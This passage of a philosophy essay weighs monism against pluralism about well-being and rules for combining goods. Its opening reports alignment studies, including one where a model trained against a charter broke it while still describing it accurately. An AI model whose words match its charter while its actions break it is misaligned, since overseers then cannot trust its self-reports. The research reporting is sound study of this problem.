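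In new cases where the methods gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples so that the clerk chose the cheaper crew against the charter, a second model followed it 13% of the time. In conversation, the second model described the charter about as accurately as the first and was about as likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. An agent's correct statements about what is good for people are therefore weak evidence about what it will do.

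The same study includes something like the withheld-goods test. The documents discussed all seven of the charter's clauses, but the examples in this part of the study required only five. A model trained on the documents and these examples followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated documents and the same examples. For smaller models, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

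The two clauses differ from omitted goods in two ways. The documents described the clauses to the model, but nobody could describe to an optimizer a good that had never occurred to anyone. On the other hand, the model had no principle from which to derive the clauses, and a good that follows from a known principle might be easier to act on. Baines and colleagues also used an artificial task, usually with a single training run for each condition, and they acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, an early study of a similar kind of training, found that the effects tended to disappear after later training in reasoning and didn't extend to more realistic tests.

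Designers also can't assume that a trained system will group values as they do. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how each change affected the models' choices on 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They then tried to predict these effects from the similarity between values. Similarity between written descriptions of the values predicted almost nothing, with a rank correlation of 0.05 (1 is perfect agreement). Similarity between patterns of activity inside the models predicted the effects better, with a correlation of 0.45.

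The evidence is indirect because these values, such as honesty, concern an assistant's conduct rather than the goods in a person's life. Still, even if a philosopher has an excellent argument that aesthetic enjoyment belongs with knowledge among those goods, a system trained to promote knowledge may not promote aesthetic enjoyment any more than it did before.

An inference about omitted goods affects the agent's choices only if its objective refers to more than the list. The designers could make the principle itself the objective, which is dangerous if the principle is false. Or they could tell the agent to promote whatever is good for people, and to treat the list and any principle as evidence about what that is. In the opening example, one outcome scored 20 for friendship and pleasure and included 50 units of knowledge, while the other scored 21 and included no knowledge. Suppose there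 is a probability *p* that knowledge is a basic good and counts as much per unit as the others, and that otherwise it counts for nothing. The first outcome then has an expected value of 20 + 50*p* and the second has 21, so the agent should choose the first if *p* is greater than 1/50, or 2%.

So an agent with this objective wouldn't need to establish a principle to protect knowledge. A fairly weak argument that knowledge might be good would be enough, and several conflicting principles could each supply such an argument.

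A weak argument can lead the agent to protect worthless things just as well. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2% probability that making elaborate sweat stains is a basic good. It finds a third outcome with 10 units of friendship, no pleasure or knowledge, and 1,000 units of sweat stains. Its expected value is 10 + (1,000 × 0.02), or 30. If the agent also gives knowledge a 2% probability of being a basic good, neither of the other outcomes is worth more than 21, so it will give up all pleasure for something that is almost certainly worthless. The designers could prevent this by limiting how much any doubtful item can add to the total, but that limit would also weaken the agent's protection of a real good it had only just begun to suspect.

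## Whether one property behind many goods brings back monism

A principle behind the list might identify goods that the list leaves out. But if Heathwood's argument is right, anyone who finds the one thing that makes all the items good has become a monist, and monists face objections of their own, such as Nozick's experience machine objection to hedonism. Whether accepting a common explanation would expose a list theorist to such objections depends partly on what monism is.

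### Counting properties, kinds of goodness and connections

By Lin's definition, a monist explains every basic good in the same way, so a desire theorist is a monist however many things Ana wants. In *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, Tucker distinguishes two views called "pluralism". He writes about what is good in general, but the distinction applies equally to well-being. Weak pluralism is the view that there is more than one good-making property. Tucker counts properties rather than good things, or even kinds of good thing, because a hedonist can accept several kinds. A hedonist thinks that some lives and some outcomes are good, but he thinks each is good because it is a pleasure or contains pleasures, so he recognizes only one good-making property.

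Strong pluralism is the view that there is more than one kind of goodness. It holds that friendship is good in one way and wisdom in another, and that we can't measure the two on one scale, just as we can't compare an amount of heat with an amount of intelligence. A list theorist needn't accept this. She can say that friendship and knowledge make Ana's life better in the same sense of "better", but because of different properties.

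Frugé counts the grounds of well-being, such as friendship and knowledge, separately from what connects them to the person, which he thinks is always her own valuing. He is therefore a monist about connections and, at least for most people, a pluralist about grounds, though he suggests that a late-stage fetus might be attracted only to comfort and so have just one ground. He thinks this combination gives him the simplicity Bradley wants without denying that many different things are good for us.

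The main explanations of the list look different depending on what we count.

| Theory | Good-making properties | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| A bare list | Several | None, or none that anyone has identified |
| Perfectionism in its usual form | One: exercising a central capacity | Unsettled (Bradford's deep problem) |
| Prinzing's perfectionism | Several, such as being a friendship | One: the person's nature |
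| Rational care | Any number | Any number |
| Reichlin's desirability view | One if desirability makes things good; several if being desirable is just what being good amounts to | Perhaps one: human nature |
| Frugé's view | Several for most people | One: the person's own valuing |

Every theory in the table is compatible with there being only one kind of goodness. Tucker makes this point about Franz Brentano and Michael Zimmerman, who hope to analyse goodness in terms of what it is fitting to love or favour. They can believe in a single kind of goodness even if many things merit love for different reasons. The same is true of analyses in terms of rational care. Ruth can think that "good for Sam" has just one meaning and still believe that friendship and mathematics are good for him because of different properties.

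Prinzing's theory is harder to classify by Lin's definition, because the first step of his explanation differs from good to good and the second always appeals to the person's nature. If we look only at the first step, he is a pluralist. But Tucker wants good-making properties to ultimately explain why a thing is good, and by that standard Prinzing looks like a monist.

It isn't obvious that Prinzing's theory has a single connection. He says that friendship benefits Ana because she is social and that health benefits her because she is an organism, which sounds like two connections. Heathwood's treatment of a similar question about hedonism helps here. A hedonist could say that his morning coffee was good for him because it was a gustatory pleasure, but the fact that the pleasure was gustatory adds no more to the explanation than the fact that it occurred on a Tuesday. If being social matters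 only because it is part of Ana's nature, her nature is the one connection. But if each part of her nature matters for its own reason, Prinzing's theory has as many connections as a list has items.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* uses a stricter standard. It defines "foundational pluralism" as the view that there is no one value that subsumes all the others, no one property of goodness, and no overarching principle of action. Many objective list theorists are not pluralists in that sense, because they believe in one property of being good for someone.

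Sumner's demand that well-being be "unitary at the level of nature", however many sources it has, gives a list theorist a middle position. His own theory meets this demand by holding, roughly, that a condition of someone's life is a source of well-being for her if she authentically endorses it, or finds it satisfying, for its own sake. Ana's friendship and her astronomy could both qualify. Heathwood classifies this as a monist theory, since it makes well-being consist in happiness, while Frugé describes it as pluralist about sources. They can agree about what Sumner believes, so it is better to check his theory for the faults of monism directly than to rely on the label.

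### Goods that a single property excludes

One fault is that a monist theory can exclude real goods. Hedonism does this if the researcher whose vaccine worked had a better life than her equally contented colleague. Sumner's theory has a similar problem, although it allows many sources of well-being. He holds that only things a person experiences can benefit her, and neither researcher lived to learn whether her vaccine worked. Frugé doesn't require this, so he can say the successful researcher benefited if she valued success. But he excludes things that a person doesn't value, such as Ana's friendship after she joins the religious order.

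Other unifying properties vary widely in how much they exclude. As the test with withheld goods showed, Hurka's measures exclude simple pleasure, while Kraut's powers exclude much less. The property of being worth wanting for someone's sake excludes nothing that is good for her.

Lists can exclude real goods too. If Mei is better off for learning of the hospital's mistake, Fletcher's list wrongly excludes knowledge. But a list is easier to repair. Fletcher could add knowledge as a seventh item without changing the other six. Someone whose single property excludes knowledge has to either change the property, which may alter what she says about everything else, or accept a second property and stop being a monist. Hurka accepted a second property to account for pleasure.

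Lin (2014), in *Pluralism about Well‐Being*, argues that monism is false whatever the goods turn out to be. He defines pluralism as the view that there is more than one basic good or more than one basic bad, so someone counts as a pluralist if they think that only pleasure is good but that both pain and deception are bad.

1. Whenever you feel a pleasure, things go better for you in one respect at exactly the times when you feel it.
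2. We can account for this only if there is a basic good that can benefit you only while you are feeling pleasure.
3. There is also a basic good that can benefit you while you are feeling no pleasure.
4. So there are at least two basic goods.

Lin doesn't name either good in the argument. The good in the second step could be pleasure or something that always accompanies pleasure, such as having an experience that you like while you are having it. Lin concludes that you can know pluralism is true even if you can't name a single basic good.

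Lin uses the argument against hedonists who adjust their theory to answer Nozick's machine, for example by giving a pleasure more weight when the person isn't deceived about what she is enjoying. On such a theory, a real friend's company can be worth more than an equally pleasant imitation. But the theory still implies that nothing can benefit someone during a period in which she feels no pleasure. If a scientist's success is good for her even in a joyless month, the adjusted theory leaves something out.

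An ordinary hedonist will reject the third step, since he thinks nothing benefits us while we feel no pleasure. A perfectionist is more likely to question the second. Kauppinen, for example, could say that pleasure benefits us exactly when we feel it because our capacity to feel reaches its built-in aim then. He could add that knowledge can benefit us at other times because a different capacity reaches its aim then. The two benefits would have the same good-making property but occur at different times. So the argument depends on whether the timing of pleasure requires a separate basic good or only separate instances of a broader one.

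Lin's argument is about basic goods, not about what makes those goods beneficial. Even if every step is correct, Frugé and Prinzing could accept the conclusion and still say that one kind of connection makes every good beneficial.

### Twelve hours of mathematics

The other fault of monism appears when someone tries to maximize well-being. If well-being is the total amount of one thing, she should find whatever produces the most of it for the least effort and do only that. A hedonist who discovered that one activity always gave the most pleasure per hour would have no reason to do anything else, except what she needed to do to continue that activity.

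Suppose Priya has 12 free hours a week to divide among mathematics, friendship and play. On one theory, these are good for her only because they exercise her human capacities. Mathematics exercises them by 3 units an hour, friendship by 2 and play by 1, and her well-being is the total. An even split gives her 12 + 8 + 4, or 24. Twelve hours of mathematics give her 36, the most she can get, so on this theory she should spend no time with her friends.

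Priya does no better with a plural list if the goods have fixed weights. Suppose each hour produces one unit of mathematical understanding, friendship or play, each good for her in its own right, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Her well-being is again 3*x* + 2*y* + *z*, so twelve hours of mathematics are still best, with a score of 36. There are now three good-making properties instead of one, but the best allocation still leaves her without friendship. An optimizer with a complete list of human goods and perfectly accurate weights would make the same choice.

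The result changes if the single property only determines which things are good for her, and a separate rule determines how they add up. Suppose mathematics, friendship and play all qualify because they exercise central capacities, and her well-being is the sum of the square roots of the hours she spends on each, so each further hour of an activity adds less than the one before. Four hours of each give her 2 + 2 + 2, or 6, while twelve hours of mathematics alone give her about 3.46.

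A monist can get a similar result without separating the two jobs. Suppose again that Priya's well-being is the total amount by which she exercises her capacities, but that each activity has diminishing returns, so that the total is 3√*x* + 2√*y* + √*z*. At the best division, a little more time would add the same amount to her well-being whichever activity she spent it on, since otherwise she could gain by moving time from one activity to another. This happens when the square roots of the hours are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, so the hours are in the ratio 9 to 4 to 1. Priya should spend about 7.7 hours on mathematics, 3.4 on friendship and 0.9 on play.

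It matters where the diminishing returns occur. If the activities produce the total at a steady rate, but each further unit of the total adds less to her well-being, her well-being is √(3*x* + 2*y* + *z*). This is highest when the total is highest, so she should still do nothing but mathematics.

| How well-being adds up | Best division of the 12 hours (mathematics, friendship, play) | Score |
|---|---|---|
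| The total of one property | 12, 0, 0 | 36 |
| A plural list with fixed weights | 12, 0, 0 | 36 |
| The sum of the square roots of three goods | 4, 4, 4 | 6 |
| One property, with diminishing returns from each activity | 7.7, 3.4, 0.9 | 13.0 |
| One property, with diminishing value of the total | 12, 0, 0 | 6 |

The scores are comparable only within a row, because each rule has its own scale. The important result is how each rule divides the hours. The rule of combination determines whether Priya's effort goes into one activity, and both monists and pluralists can adopt a rule that spreads it out or one that doesn't. A pluralist who added up the squares of the hours would favour specialization even more strongly than fixed weights do, since twelve hours of one activity would score 144 and an even split only 48.

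Even a sound rule for combining goods gives no weight to a good that the theory excludes. If a list omits friendship, someone who maximizes the sum of the square roots of the remaining two goods will give six hours each to mathematics and play, and none to friendship. Concentration depends on how the goods combine, but a good is excluded because the principle or the list doesn't count it as good.

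Even someone who cares only about a total rarely spends all her time on one activity, because she gets tired. By the twelfth hour of mathematics, Priya would get little out of continuing. But if an optimizer found a way to keep her fresh, it would no longer have a reason to let her see her friends, unless its objective counted each additional hour of mathematics for less.

Strong pluralists avoid the problem differently. If mathematics and friendship have kinds of goodness with no common scale, there is no total to maximize. Tucker points out that most theories on which we ought to do the most good would then make no sense. Priya would also have no way to compare an even split with twelve hours of mathematics, although the even split seems clearly better. In a simpler comparison, Heathwood says that understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is surely better than enjoying one lick of a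 lollipop. If we can compare understanding with pleasure in that case, it is hard to maintain that they have no common scale.

### Balance and lopsided lives

Hurka had a rule for combining perfections in mind well before he accepted pleasure as a separate good. His article *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987) argues that, other things being equal, a life that balances goods such as knowledge and achievement is better than one narrowly devoted to a single good. He uses indifference graphs from economics, in which each curve joins all the combinations that are equally good. The curves are straight lines if knowledge and achievement have fixed weights, but bend if balance matters.

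The square-root rule gives curves that bend the way Hurka wants. Four units of knowledge and four of achievement score 2 + 2, or 4. Nine units of knowledge and one of achievement score 3 + 1, also 4, so the lopsided life needs ten units to be as good as a balanced life with eight. In the lopsided life, a little more achievement adds about three times as much to the score as the same amount of knowledge. Hurka likewise thinks that the relative value of a further unit of one perfection depends on how much of each the person already has.

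This doesn't mean that everyone should divide her time equally. A person who takes up six instruments may play none of them well, and a person who does nothing but practise the violin may become dull company and a worse musician. Hurka considers practical effects like these alongside the value of balance, and concludes that the best life for most people involves moderate specialization in one or a few goods.

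The claim about balance doesn't follow from the perfectionist principle that it is good to develop human nature. That principle is compatible with adding up perfections at fixed weights and with giving extra credit for balance. A list theorist has the same choice. Hurka's later book *The Best Things in Life* defends a list of five goods, and its final chapter is about whether we can compare different goods and whether it is better to specialize or to be well-rounded, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

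Pummer (2017) argues in *Lopsided Lives* that pluralists have no good way to make this choice. He considers lives that score very high on some goods and very low on others, and thinks pluralists must accept one of three implausible results. The rules above can illustrate these results.

- **Implausible comparisons.** On the square-root rule, a friendless and playless life with 100 units of mathematics scores 10, and a life with 4 units of each good scores 6. Enough mathematics can make up for having no friends at all.
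- **Hypersensitivity.** If we multiply the amounts instead, a life with no friendship scores zero however much it has of everything else. But suppose someone has 1,000 units each of mathematics and play. With no friendship she scores 0, and with a thousandth of a unit she scores 1,000, far more than the 64 of the balanced life. One friendly nod could turn a worthless life into a splendid one.
- **Arbitrary limits.** We could set a ceiling on how much mathematics can add to a life, but then a mathematician who had reached it would gain nothing from her greatest discovery.

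Pummer thinks pluralists must also explain how different goods combine, and that the difficulty of doing so pushes us towards simpler theories, hedonism in particular. The difficulty is real, but it isn't clear that monists escape it. A perfectionist with one good-making property still has to say how a life with a brilliant mind and a neglected body compares with a more balanced one. A hedonist can avoid the question of how pleasure combines with friendship by denying that friendship is good in itself, but his theory then has the fault of excluding a good.

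Lin (2024), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Pluralism about Well-Being*, discusses a related worry. There seems to be a limit to how well your life can go if you never feel pleasure and spend two years in unrelenting agony. But if knowledge is also a basic good, it seems that enough of it could make you as well off as you like. Diminishing returns alone don't prevent this, because a quantity can grow more and more slowly and still pass any limit, as square roots do. A pluralist needs a rule on which the benefits of knowledge approach a ceiling, at least in a life with that much pain, and a reason for that rule besides the wish to avoid this result.

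### Whether something is lost when the better option wins

Critics also object that monism can't explain why we lose something even when we choose well. Heathwood illustrates this with Michael Stocker's example of choosing between a day lying on a beach and a day discussing philosophy. Even if the beach would give you the better day and you choose it, you might reasonably regret the understanding you missed. By contrast, it would be silly to choose a large chocolate milkshake and then regret not having the medium one. Stocker concludes that the regret you feel on the beach makes sense only if different values are at stake.

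Johnson (1996) sets out the reasoning behind this. If it is irrational to choose less than the best, it seems irrational to regret not having done so. Regret makes sense if the worse option was better in some way, as the philosophy was better for your understanding. But if pleasure is the only value and you chose the greater pleasure, the smaller one wasn't better in any way, so there is nothing to regret.

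In *Monism, Pluralism and Rational Regret*, Hurka (1996) argues that a monist can make sense of regret too. He thinks we should care about each good in proportion to how good it is. If a greater and a lesser good both exist, you should be pleased about both, but more pleased about the greater. If you could have only one and rightly chose the greater, you should be glad to have it but a little sorry to miss the lesser.

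The important question for Hurka is whether the good you chose includes the one you gave up. Hooker (1996) explains the argument with a case in which you can give someone either one pleasure or that same pleasure and another. If you give her both, she has missed nothing. But suppose you can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another. The five units are not part of the ten, so if you choose the ten, you can regret that the other person went without, even if you believe pleasure is the only good. Hurka says the same about pleasures at different times and pleasures that feel different, such as those of eating bagels and discussing philosophy.

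Several philosophers discussed the article on BEARS, an online review service at Brown University. One of them, McIntyre, describes someone who eats two bagels, feels too full, and slightly regrets not having eaten just one. This looks like regret for something she did get. Hurka could answer that she regrets missing the comfort she would have felt after one bagel.

Johnson's objection is more serious. A hedonistic monist thinks the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure, so Johnson asks why it should matter whose pleasure you gave up. If it matters because the other person deserved it just as much, then justice is a second good, and if it matters because she was your friend, then friendship is. Hurka replies that by calling regret rational he means only that it is fitting in itself, and that he doesn't assume anything about maximizing. This seems to be a good reply. A doctor who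 can save either five patients or one should save the five, and it is fitting for her to grieve for the one, even if she doesn't think his life had a different kind of value from theirs.

Stocker (1996) agrees that such regret is rational but thinks anyone who feels it is already a pluralist. He regrets having to spend most of his free time with a sick child when he would like to divide it more equally between the child and the child's brother. In his view, each person is a separate locus of value, and someone who cares which child gets his time, and not just how much good it does in total, recognizes more than one value.

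He also warns that a clever theorist can make any theory look monistic by hiding its pluralism in what he calls the function, the part that derives claims about what is right from claims about what is good. For example, she could say there is only one good but it counts for more when your own child receives it.

Hurka answers that the number of values in a theory depends only on what the theory implies about value. A theory is monistic if it gives a single, uniform explanation of why all good things are good. If we call a theory pluralistic merely because it allows for regret, then the claim that only pluralists can allow for regret is trivially true. Hurka believes in several goods himself, but he wants to show that we can explain what we regret without the separate value for each pleasure and each person that Stocker's view requires.

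Hurka's argument applies to Priya whichever rule she follows. If she spends all twelve hours on mathematics because it gives the highest total, she can still regret missing evenings with her friends, because twelve hours of mathematics don't include any. But this doesn't explain why she should have had some. To explain that, a monist needs a rule with diminishing returns from each activity. Stocker's warning also applies to rules for combining the goods in a single life.

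Suppose the returns diminish because Priya is repeating herself by the tenth hour, and so exercises her capacities less than she did in the first. Her well-being is still the total of one property, and there is no reason to suspect a second value. But suppose she exercises them just as much in the tenth hour, and the theory gives that hour less weight because she has already done so much mathematics. Then the source of the exercise matters as well as the amount. The theorist can say that this weighting is part of the rule of combination, and that exercising a capacity is still the only thing that makes anything good for Priya. The theorist would remain a monist by Hurka's definition, but would have to explain why an hour with friends is worth more than an hour of mathematics that exercises Priya's capacities just as much.
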